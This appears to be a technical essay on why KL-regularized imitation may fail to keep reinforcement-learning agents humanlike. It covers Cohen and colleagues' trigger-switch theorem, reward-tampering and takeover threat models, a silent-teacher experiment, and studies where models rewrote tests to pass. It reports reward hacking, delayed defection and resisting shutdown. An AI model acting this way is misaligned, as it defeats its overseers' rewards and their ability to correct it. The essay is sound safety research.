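A single prediction of one in a million looks the same in all three cases, but later predictions can differ. If human lapses are independent, the probability of further silence stays at one in a million after the first silence. In the two-hypothesis mixture, it rises to about a half after the first silence and nearly one after the second. A badly fitted model could show either pattern or a different one. Developers could therefore learn something by writing the beginning of an inhuman behavior into the transcript and checking whether the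 model predicts more of it. This check isn't decisive because real lapses can also persist, as when a teacher leaves the room and misses several questions in a row.

### Could a narrower class exclude the bad hypotheses?

Developers might leave hypotheses like the 2030 switch out of the class. A hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero whatever the data, so these hypotheses would no longer make it possible for an agent to stay silent with only a small KL divergence from the imitator.

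One drawback is that the guarantee applies only if τ is in the class, and human behavior does change abruptly when something new happens. A teacher who hears a fire alarm for the first time stops answering questions and leaves the building. An imitator whose hypotheses contain no such switches would predict this badly, and might keep doing so no matter how many alarms it observed.

Someone also has to choose which hypotheses to leave out. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4, 8 and 11 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit these data when every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 19. For the input 0, the first function predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so a preference for small families doesn't favor either one. f(x)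 = x seems the better guess because of a preference that didn't come from the data. To exclude every inhuman hypothesis about the teachers without excluding any human ones, developers would need a description of what humans never do, and they could use that description to block those actions directly.

A milder option is to keep the switch hypotheses but reduce their weight. Dividing the weight of each by a billion would add 20.7 nats to the penalty for permanent silence and, if the teachers really have one such switch, the same amount to the bound on the imitator's total loss. Ten thousand genuine switches would add 207,000 nats, far less than the 693 million above. But switches are hard to identify. A switch can be hidden in a program in countless ways, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behavior changes after a given event. The method might work in a restricted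 class where switches are easy to recognize, but restricting the class brings back the other drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the broad class and replacing the averaging with a pessimistic rule.

### How far neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic as a machine learning algorithm. But they argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should cause concern about systems that approach that ideal.

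The training objective gives some reason to expect a trained network to resemble a Bayesian mixture. If each training text comes from a source drawn at random with weights w, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture with those weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several types of neural network on the output of a universal computer. Transformers, the type behind current language models, predicted it best, although they did worse at sequence lengths they had not been trained on. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews other controlled tasks in which small transformers came close to the exact Bayesian predictions.

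Networks may also favor simple functions before they see any data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that the functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings. It is still unknown whether this preference extends to short programs in general.

Direct tests of language models are less favorable. Zenil and colleagues checked 26 of them against the guarantee, using streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Their benchmark was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which resembles Laplace's rule but adds one half to each count instead of one. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code needs. On streams of 24 digits, every language model exceeded that limit at least once. Each model's largest gap ranged from 4.5 to 128 bits, with a median of 36.5. On streams of 256 digits,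 the gap settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three closest models, as it also would for a mixture with a smaller weight on the code, but kept growing for three others.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) enumerated 86 million short programs and computed the exact posterior predictions. Language models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but in 45 of the 46 configurations where their probabilities were available, these were further from the exact ones than random keystrokes would be. The researchers hadn't told the models which programs or prior to assume, so part of the gap may come from a different prior rather than faulty updating.

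Another test uses the fact that a Bayesian predictor can't expect its own future predictions to drift in a known direction. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models in 2024 and concluded that the models aren't Bayesian in general.

These results count against using the exact 13.8-nat figure, or any formula based on program length, for a real language model, but they don't show that real models exclude inhuman behavior. In Zenil and colleagues' tests, every model gave some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 rules could produce, so the models differed from the ideal partly by allowing continuations it would rule out.

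The safety problem also requires much less than a full resemblance. It arises if, in an unfamiliar situation, the model gives some simple inhuman behavior a probability that isn't astronomically small, and then predicts that the behavior will continue once it has begun. Tests on streams of digits don't measure either property in a chat between a teacher and a student. Cohen and colleagues' experiment came closer to measuring them, because it trained an RL agent to play the teacher and rewarded it for sentiment, while a KL budget kept it near a language model.

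## How an optimizer turns that weight into reward-seeking behavior

The construction used for the teacher who falls silent in 2030 works for any rule of behavior that a short program can express, which may include "from 2030 on, collect as much reward as possible." The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence is based on this idea.

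### The theorem

The setting is one long life instead of separate conversations. Actions and observations alternate. Trusted humans choose the actions for the first k steps, and the agent chooses them from then until step m. The imitator is the Bayesian mixture ξ with the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. It predicts the humans' actions, and it also serves as the agent's model of the world by predicting the observations. The other terms are:

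- U, the utility function, gives every complete history of m steps a score between 0 and 1. It is what the agent maximizes, so it corresponds to the proxy reward and not to the designers' true utility. A typical U adds up the rewards among the observations and rescales the sum.
- h is the history so far. V^π(h) is the expected score if π chooses the remaining actions and ξ supplies the observations. V*(h) is the highest expected score that any policy can reach.
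- E is an event, defined as a set of histories. An example from Cohen and colleagues is the set of histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that can tell whether a history is in the set.
- ξ(h) is the probability that the mixture gave to the history (in the proof, to the observations in it).
- v is any number below V*(h).
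- d is a constant number of bits, the same for every U, every E and every length of life.

Suppose that E occurs for the first time at the end of h. Then for any v below V*(h), there is a policy π with V^π(h) > v and

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] · ln 2

The divergence covers the period from h to the end of the agent's life, under the observations that make it largest. The trusted policy τ doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds no matter how careful the demonstrators were.

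The sum in brackets is in bits, and multiplying it by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to nats. The formula in the 2024 preprint divides by log 2 instead, but the preprint's derivation leads to multiplication. The correct bound is a little under half the printed one, which makes the result stronger.

### The proof

The proof starts by writing the reward-seeking policy as a program. No program can calculate ξ exactly, so this one can't simply calculate the best action under ξ. But a program can approximate a policy's value multiplied by ξ(h) from below, getting closer the longer it runs. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the program a target, u = v·ξ(h), and have it try planners with more and more computing time until one planner's value multiplied by ξ(h) exceeds u. The program then uses that planner. The search ends only because v is below the optimum.

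The program for the resulting policy, π*, needs a description of U, the number u, and a fixed amount of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. That fixed code makes up most of d.

Next, take every program s in the hypothesis class and build a twin for it: if E has not happened in the history, run s; otherwise run π*. The twin is also a valid program, so it is in the class too. It is longer than s by at most

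Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(u)

bits, and so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.

Each twin makes the same predictions as its original until E, so their odds after h are the same as in the prior. The originals make up the whole class, so their posterior weights add up to 1. The twins' combined weight is therefore more than 2^(−Δ).

After E, all the twins predict the same thing, which is that π* will choose the actions. For any sequence of actions a and any observations, then,

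ξ(a) > 2^(−Δ) · π*(a)

Taking logarithms gives ln(π*(a)/ξ(a)) < Δ·ln 2, and averaging over the actions of π* gives the theorem.

The earlier inequality KL(π‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(π)) already gives a finite bound. Summing over the twins gives a tighter one, because it depends only on the Δ extra bits and not on the bits needed to describe ordinary teaching.

### Thirty bits for a lifetime

Suppose Δ is 30 bits. Then the KL divergence of π* from the imitator is at most 20.8 nats, whether the agent has a thousand replies left or a billion. Over a million replies, the average is at most about 0.00002 nats per reply.

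An agent with a smaller budget can still follow π* with some probability. When E occurs, it could choose at random whether to follow π* or keep imitating. If it follows π* with probability p, the divergence is at most 20.8p nats, so a budget of 10 nats allows it to follow π* for the rest of its life with a probability of at least 48 percent.

A penalty may restrain the agent even less. If π* gets 0.3 more reward per reply than imitation does, it gets 300 more over a thousand replies. With λ at 1, the penalty subtracts at most 20.8 from that gain.

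A LessWrong reader discussing the work of Cohen and colleagues compared the problem to adversarial examples, such as images changed slightly to fool a classifier. The reader wondered whether it would help to measure KL at several scales, for instance on summaries of the conversation as well as on its tokens. But by the data-processing inequality, summaries of π*'s behavior can't diverge from summaries of ξ's behavior by more than the full transcripts do. Such a check could help only if it used a separate predictor that assigned inhuman summaries a lower probability than ξ does.

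A length of 30 bits is probably unrealistic. A program of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of ordinary text, and code for a search tree and Bayes' rule would probably be longer than that in most programming languages. The bound for 1,000 bits is 693 nats. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a budget of 10 or 20 nats fails, but it proves that the necessary budget depends on the length of a description and not on how long the inhuman behavior lasts or how harmful it is.

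The true divergence could also be well below the bound, because the bound counts the planner's code as if it had to be written from scratch. A program that predicts human teachers probably contains some code for planning toward goals, since teachers plan. A twin could reuse that code, though nobody knows how many bits this would save.

### Waiting for the trigger

The theorem concerns an agent for which E has just occurred. An agent with a lifetime KL budget can imitate ξ exactly until E occurs, which leaves the whole budget available at that point.

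Suppose a teaching agent will send ten million replies in its lifetime, the first million of them before 2030. Imitating humans earns an average of 0.6 per reply, and π* earns 0.99. If the agent imitates until 2030 and then switches to π*, its lifetime average is 0.951. Waiting lowers that average by 0.039, but the switch then requires at most Δ bits. Cohen and colleagues note that waiting works only if the rewards don't require urgent action.

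An event can also depend on the agent's own actions. For example, a policy could write a nonsense word that appears nowhere in the record and use it as the trigger. The only additional divergence would come from writing that word.

Developers could remove a particular trigger by making it happen while humans are still choosing the actions. If human teachers work through a simulated 2030 and keep teaching, the twins that predict a change in behavior whenever that date appears lose nearly all their weight. Developers would have to do this separately for each event, and there would always be events they hadn't covered.

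Language models usually begin each conversation with an empty context, and their weights stay fixed during use. Unlike in this setting, then, nothing from the last conversation affects the base model's predictions in the next, and the switch requires the same divergence each time. But E also remains just as unprecedented, so a budget per conversation that is large enough for one switch allows a switch in every conversation after E.

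### Why more transcripts barely help

Cohen and colleagues argue that a longer record of human actions hardly makes a looser KL budget safer, even though it brings a Bayesian imitator closer to the humans. The number of human actions, k, doesn't appear in the bound. A longer record matters mainly because more simple events have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. They suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your second month of life with the simplest one of last month.

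Their Proposition 2 shows that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur by time t grows more slowly than every computable function of t that tends to infinity. The proof uses only the event "the history is now T steps long", where T is greater than t. That event is certain to happen, has never happened before when it does, and takes about as many bits to describe as T itself. The proof then needs only a bound on the complexity of the simplest whole number above t, which Zvonkin and Levin established in 1970.

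The argument is short when f is computable and never decreases. Suppose f(t) = j, and let N be the first number at which f exceeds j. N is larger than t, and a program can compute it from f and j alone. Specifying j takes a little more than log₂ j bits, which is less than j when j is large. So for large j, some number beyond t has a description shorter than f(t).

The proposition allows that number to be arbitrarily far away, but a real agent has a limited life. If the agent is willing to wait as long as the history so far, it can always use the next power of two, and specifying 2^j takes roughly log₂ j bits. After a billion steps, the next power is 2³⁰, and its exponent takes about 4.9 bits. After a billion billion steps, it is 2⁶⁰, and its exponent takes about 5.9 bits. Making the history a billion times longer therefore adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, compared with 20.7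 nats under Laplace's rule for an event that had never occurred. An agent willing to wait at most 1 percent of the history so far needs a more exact number, which takes only about seven extra bits.

The term K(v·ξ(h)) complicates Cohen and colleagues' claim that their result is independent of k except for the complexity of events. The probability of the history, ξ(h), shrinks as the history gets longer, and a program needs some description of the target u = v·ξ(h). They concede that this term is harder to understand, but point out that one can choose v to make the product a simple number, perhaps at some loss of value.

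We can estimate how this term grows. If an ideal predictor needs L bits to encode the observations in h, then ξ(h) = 2^(−L). We can write the target as u = a·2^(−n), where n has to be close to L because each unit of error that puts u below the optimum halves the value the search will accept. For a history with a billion bits of surprising observations, specifying the whole number n takes about 40 bits, including prefix-free overhead, and specifying a to within about 1 percent takes another seven. This term alone could then contribute about 47 bits, or 33 nats.

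That is more than the whole allowance in the 30-bit example. It also grows faster than K(E), by about one bit each time L doubles. Increasing L from a billion bits to a trillion adds around 7 nats. Regularities in how well ξ predicts could make the number shorter, but in general the safe budget may rise with the logarithm of the data. That growth is slow, so a thousandfold larger record would not allow a much larger budget.

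### When near-maximal reward is dangerous

The theorem alone does not imply harm. It concerns policies that score nearly as high as possible, which would be welcome if the best way to score well were to teach well. Cohen and colleagues cite three lines of work for the view that near-maximal reward is often a bad sign. In one, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that when resources are limited, maximizing a function of only some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. In another, Turner and colleagues found that optimal policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal.

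The third argument concerns the reward signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The designers send a high reward when they are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. An agent that concludes this has an incentive to intervene in the process that delivers the reward.

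To keep its reward near the maximum permanently, the agent would also have to stop anyone from switching it off or correcting the reward signal. The University of Oxford's public summary *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the feared outcome as competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people unable to grow food.

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions, which Michael Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They are roughly that a sufficiently advanced agent

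- generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do;
- weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly;
- has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal;
- can cheaply test that hypothesis against the intended one;
- can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out, given enough possible actions;
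- can beat a weaker agent in a game that it is possible to win.

Some of these assumptions clearly fail in some settings. Cohen gives the example of an agent that has only ever played chess, for which "reward comes from winning on the board" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the score. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes may decide the test isn't worth running, because it would take up much of that time. The essay gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to the assumptions would violate at least one of them, and Cohen deliberately biased its figures toward optimism.

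The essay also lists agents "tightly regularized to a policy that imitates humans" as a possible exception to its criticism of existing safety proposals. The later theorem narrows that exception. If the policy is a Bayesian imitator, the regularization is tight enough only if it keeps the total KL divergence over the agent's lifetime below the amount needed to switch to reward-seeking behavior.

Better rewards might remove some of the danger. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how an agent may gain by altering the program that calculates its reward, and examines designs meant to remove that incentive. The theorem would still apply to an agent with one of these designs, since it holds for any computable U. Whether the resulting policy is harmful would then depend on the best achievable outcome under the new U. The chat teacher's limited set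 of actions also restricts the harm it can do, since a policy that can only write a few hundred tokens to a simulated student can ruin the lesson but can't, for example, take over a power station.

What the reward depends on also matters. *When can a mimic surprise you?*, a post about models that imitate their training data, distinguishes controlling features of the model's own output from controlling features of the world. Asking an ideal mimic for a cheerful line of teaching produces roughly what one would expect from a cheerful teacher. But when an operator tunes the mimic to control something in the world that it wouldn't normally control fully, its output should diverge from forecasts based on the training data. One example is the student's mood, which a teacher influences but doesn't fully control.

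Finally, V^π is an expected score according to ξ, and the real score may be lower. The bound on a Bayesian predictor's total error applies only along the history that actually happens, so it doesn't ensure accurate predictions about actions that nobody has tried. A plan for seizing control of the reward would consist of such actions. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is clever enough to recognize the strategies that work. A less clever agent might attempt a takeover and fail, which would be better than a success but could still do great damage.

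### Whether a real predictor contains such a twin

Cohen and colleagues argue that nearly reward-maximizing policies are simple, which is true in their formalism. In the teaching example, the sentiment classifier's scores arrive as observations, so U only has to add them up, and its description can leave out the classifier's millions of parameters. The agent's model of the world also has a short description, since a short program defines Solomonoff induction. If U adds up rewards only to a certain date, its description must include that date, but a round date takes few bits.

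Simplicity here means a short description, regardless of running time. The program for π* searches through every possible future using every possible hypothesis, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize the time this takes. A neural network does limited computation for each token, so it can't represent a hypothesis that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, even if the program is short.

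Replacing ξ with something computable doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, a predictor could average over all programs that finish within a second. A planner that consults this mixture takes much longer than a second, so it isn't one of the programs in the mixture, and the proof fails at the step that puts the twins in the class. (The target u would no longer be needed, because the planner could calculate the best action exactly.) A faster planner with a cruder model of the world could still be in the class, but it would earn less reward and might take more bits to describe.

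The inference that high-reward behavior has a short description is the weakest step in the argument when applied to real models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model experiment doesn't test it, because the behavior their agent adopted was simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal. The rest of the argument requires only that some inhuman behavior is simple for the model and happens to earn high reward.

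Proposition 2 uses numbered steps as triggers because they are guaranteed to keep coming in any environment, but the theorem itself applies to every describable event. That broader scope matters in practice, since nothing about teaching changes at step 1,073,741,824 and a network given only the current conversation can't count that far. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time. A teacher's equivalents might be a new kind of exam or a student who turns out to be another AI system. People might behave differently in such situations, so a good predictor should assign less confident probabilities to their actions, and an inhuman continuation might well get more weight than it would at an arbitrary step.

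### From a policy that exists to a policy that training finds

The theorem establishes that a policy worth more than v exists within the KL budget. An ideal optimizer would choose the best policy within the budget, which must also be worth more than v. If every policy worth that much is dangerous, the one it chooses is dangerous too. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any given KL budget, some program approaches the best value achievable within it as the program's computing time grows.

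Current training methods are much further from this ideal. They mostly reinforce actions that the policy has already sampled, and a course of action with 30 bits of surprise is sampled about once in a billion attempts. Training could reach it sooner if the first few steps toward it earned reward on their own, or if the agent could plan with a model of the world and predict the result without trying it.

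Some critics doubt that RL produces agents that seek reward at all. They hold that reward shapes an agent's habits during training and needn't become its goal. In a comment on Cohen's essay, one critic gives the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but declines them because he also knows they would change what he wants.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early rewards in each game as evidence of what produces reward and then act on that evidence, which amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. It would probably try the same approach outside games after finding that it works in new ones. The reply is fairly convincing for agents that have to learn new tasks from reward while in use. It is less convincing for a model that has fixed weights and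 receives no reward after training, since it can do well by repeating what worked before.

A trigger that lies in the future creates a further obstacle. A training run that ends in 2026 never rewards anything the agent does in 2030. A policy that imitates people until 2030 and then seeks reward earns the same reward during the run as one that imitates people throughout, so training can't select the first over the second. The waiting strategy would arise only if the agent made the plan itself, or if what it learned in other new situations carried over to this one.

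## Experiments in which optimization exploits the model of humans

Some inhuman behavior is much easier for training to find than a plan that it would sample only once in a billion attempts, which it may never find. In an experiment on the chat between a teacher and a student, Cohen and colleagues used ordinary RL with a hard limit on the KL divergence for the whole conversation, and the teacher learned to say nothing.

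### The silent teacher

The base policy β was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in the version trained only to predict text. The agent chose tokens when the latest label in the transcript was "Teacher:", and Mixtral also chose the tokens when the label was "Student:". The sentiment classifier was a small model called DistilBERT, and the agent received the classifier's score at the end of each student reply. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, so the agent was maximizing the sum of the scores.

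The student was far more predictable than a person would be, because Cohen and colleagues sampled its lines at a temperature of 0.05, where a model almost always picks its most likely next token. They used a temperature of 1 for the teacher's base policy, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The policy network had the KL budget built into it. A single trained layer took Mixtral's internal activations as input and output new probabilities for the 32,000 possible tokens. An extra output set the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The program then mixed the new probabilities with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gave that much divergence. After each token, it subtracted the log-ratio ln(π/β) for the chosen token from the remaining budget. The total budget rose slowly from zero during the first half of training and then stayed at 10 or 20 nats.

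Cohen and colleagues ran this three times with 20 nats and four times with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized policy does, but one of the four attempts at 10 nats still failed to find the high-reward strategy.

### Why silence paid

An empty reply from the student has neutral sentiment and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply would earn more, but an empty exchange takes far fewer tokens. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8. In 240 tokens, six ordinary exchanges earn a total of 5.4, and thirty empty ones earn 15. The agent was therefore exploiting the way the reward was summed over replies, perhaps more than any mistake by the classifier. If the reward had been the average sentiment, a pleasant conversation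 would have earned more than silence.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used a large part of it to make its first few replies empty. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so further empty replies added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which made room for more exchanges and again added divergence only at the start. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the agent used nearly all of it trying to stay silent and partly succeeded.

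The two-hypothesis mixture described earlier has the same pattern of costs, and so does the reward-seeking policy in the main theorem.

The silent teacher does not contradict a lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies language models that learn from majority votes over their own answers. According to the lemma, if a policy's reasoning has collapsed into a fixed pattern, its KL divergence from the reference grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The proof assumes that the collapsed text differs from the reference by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of its tokens. The silent teacher violates this assumption because, after a few empty lines, the reference gives another one a high probability.

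Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The agents with 20 nats over 512 tokens also gave more empty replies than those with 10 nats over 256, even though both budgets average 0.039 nats per token.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also compared pairs of transcripts, judging which teacher was better and which was "more complex/unpredictable". The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the less optimized teacher, with 95 percent intervals.

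| Pair | Chose the less optimized teacher as better | Chose it as more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 20 nats | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| Base policy against 10 nats | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

The interval widths correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison. They reflect chance in the choice of transcripts and are little help in estimating how much another training run might differ.

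### How rare are silent teachers among humans?

The 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues guess that it was more than 10 nats from the process that generated Mixtral's training data. A policy that always falls silent is more than 10 nats from any source that does so in fewer than one in 22,026 (e¹⁰) conversations. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of the conversations collected for training.

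That threshold applies only to an agent that always falls silent, and the 10-nat agent didn't. If an agent falls silent in half of its conversations, the same argument gives more than 10 nats only when the source falls silent less than once in about 1.9 billion conversations. The 20-nat agent is closer to always falling silent, but the argument shows that it is more than 20 nats from the source only if silent teachers are rarer than one in 485 million. Other differences between the agents and real teachers would add to the divergence, so these thresholds may be stricter than necessary. Nobody has measured any of these frequencies.

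Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, not from a collection of lessons. Some of that text might be worksheets with blank spaces after "Teacher:" and "Student:", or transcripts that lost their contents when a program copied them from a web page. If so, Mixtral could be predicting its training text correctly, but that text isn't a record of trusted teachers. Better data might help with this problem, but a better predictor wouldn't.

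The numerical claim is therefore a guess, and Cohen and colleagues present it as one. The qualitative claim is much better supported, because hardly any human teacher would give an apologetic student repeated empty replies, and a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats didn't prevent this.

### Limits of the evidence

The experiment doesn't test whether near-optimal policies have short descriptions, because silence has a short description whatever the reward is, and it happened to score well here. If the classifier had scored empty replies as zero, the best strategy might have been complicated enough to need far more than 20 nats of KL divergence.

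Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator, although its training objective is the right one from a Bayesian point of view. Continued silence could add little KL divergence simply because language models generally tend to repeat patterns in their context, without anything like a posterior over hypotheses. The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event, and the agent could begin to depart from the model of human behavior in an ordinary conversation.

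The optimizer may partly explain the preference for simple behavior. The trained part of the policy was a single layer, which could probably learn a constant habit more easily than a subtle manipulation of the student. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and they consider both their base model and their RL process too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes.

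Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo are also years behind the best models of late 2026, and a newer base model might be quicker to predict that a silent teacher will speak again. The judge's age matters less, since a teacher who says nothing is obviously worse than one who talks. The student is a more important weakness, because a real student would probably ask whether the teacher was still there, and that question would interrupt the run of empty replies.

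The experiment supports the weaker claim from the discussion of real predictors, that a language model can give some simple inhuman behavior a probability that isn't astronomically small, and then predict that it will continue. RL found such a behavior in all six runs that Cohen and colleagues kept.

### The comparison with adversarial examples

One reader compared this result to adversarial examples, in which someone attacking an image classifier maximizes the score of a wrong label while keeping the altered image close to a real one. RL with a KL limit similarly maximizes a faulty reward while keeping the policy close to a base model. Both searches can find cases that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, so good performance on ordinary samples gives little assurance.

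The parallel with image attacks is closer for the reward than for the model of humans. An image attack starts from a real photograph and makes changes that a person may not notice. The silent teacher started from a partly wrong model of how people write, and a human reviewer could easily have caught its failure by reading the transcript. A policy that flatters the student a little too much might be harder to catch.

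The reader got the idea of measuring KL at several scales from defenses for image classifiers. One of these, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines a classifier's predictions at several resolutions. Its developers claimed 72 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 48 percent on the harder CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) points out that researchers had also claimed high robustness for earlier defenses built from similar techniques. The reader suspected that weird conversation transcripts with a low KL would have weird summaries, but noted that someone would have to test whether the model gives those summaries a low probability.

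### Rare faults that training amplifies

More recent experiments show how far RL can raise the rate of a behavior that was rare in the imitation data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one with the numbers and a space for the solution, and the other with the test. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the test passed anyway. The training reward depended mostly on whether the test passed, with a small part for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right.

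Before RL, they trained the models to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. After this training, the models cheated at a rate near zero. RL then raised the rate within 100 steps in the models that learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3 percent of puzzles when it always chose its most likely token, and on 85 percent when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

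Imitation seems to have determined both whether and how that model cheated. It almost always rewrote the test to return "true". Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model that learned to cheat through RL without having imitated o4-mini, always changed the target number instead. Only two of the eight models that went straight to RL learned to cheat.

Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after it imitated the cheats, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples to 5, 10 or 20 percent, three small models learned to cheat, generally sooner and more often at the higher shares.

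The demonstrator here was another AI system that sometimes cheated, so the base policy was right to give cheating some probability, and better imitation wouldn't have removed it. The experiment wasn't designed to test a KL budget, but raising the probability of cheating from 1.2 to 96 percent takes at least 4.1 nats per puzzle. If the rate after imitation was only one in 10,000, the increase takes at least 8.7 nats, so a budget of 10 nats allows it in either case.

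A similar but much less serious case occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had been training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward for that personality tended to favor answers with creature words. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

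The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training may have reinforced the habit by reusing the models' own outputs as examples to imitate. A base policy trained on such examples would give mentions of goblins a higher probability, and a KL penalty toward that policy would help preserve them.

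The company doesn't report any KL figures, but a KL limit could hardly have prevented the original rise. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before training and 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards. The smallest divergence that allows this is about 0.0001 nats per answer.

### When the base policy's odds survive

In the puzzle experiment, an honest solution and a successful cheat earned the same reward for passing the test. One might expect RL to increase both equally, and at the exact optimum of the penalized objective it would. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known property as the baseline for a study of when training departs from it. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the formula for the tilted policy gives

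π*(y)/π*(y′) = [β(y)/β(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/λ)

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds are the same as in the base policy for every positive λ. Training changes how often the model gives a rewarded response, but not the proportions among responses with the same reward.

This can be strong protection. Suppose the base policy encourages the student with probability 0.02 and makes a threat with probability one in a billion, and both responses earn a reward of 0.9. At the optimum, encouragement is 20 million times as likely as a threat, however weak the penalty. More generally, if some human-like response with base probability b earns at least as much reward as an inhuman response with base probability q, the optimal policy gives the inhuman response a probability of at most q/b.

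The protection weakens exponentially as the difference in reward grows. For the threat to become as likely as encouragement, its reward would need to be 0.84 higher with λ at 0.05, but only 0.084 higher with λ at 0.005. Small differences also add up in long episodes, since an advantage of 0.01 per reply amounts to 10 over a thousand replies. The silent teacher faced no such protection, because its many empty exchanges received more total reward than an ordinary conversation.

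Even when cheats and honest solutions earn equal rewards, the protection from the KL penalty depends on how likely the base policy is to solve the given prompt honestly rather than cheat. If the base policy solves a problem honestly once in 100 million attempts but cheats once in 10,000, then cheats outnumber honest solutions by 10,000 to one at the optimum. This is most likely to happen on problems that the base policy rarely solves, and developers often use RL to get solutions to those problems.

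A KL budget larger than the task requires can fail to favor the policy closer to the base policy. Suppose the base policy passes a test honestly 30 percent of the time and by cheating 0.1 percent of the time. A policy that always passes, with honest passes and cheating in the same ratio as in the base policy, has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from it. A policy that always cheats has a divergence of 6.9 nats. A budget of 10 nats allows both policies, and both earn the maximum reward, so the objective doesn't favor either. A KL penalty would favor the first because its divergence is smaller.

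Actual training can stray from the optimum in either direction because all prompts share the same parameters. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed.

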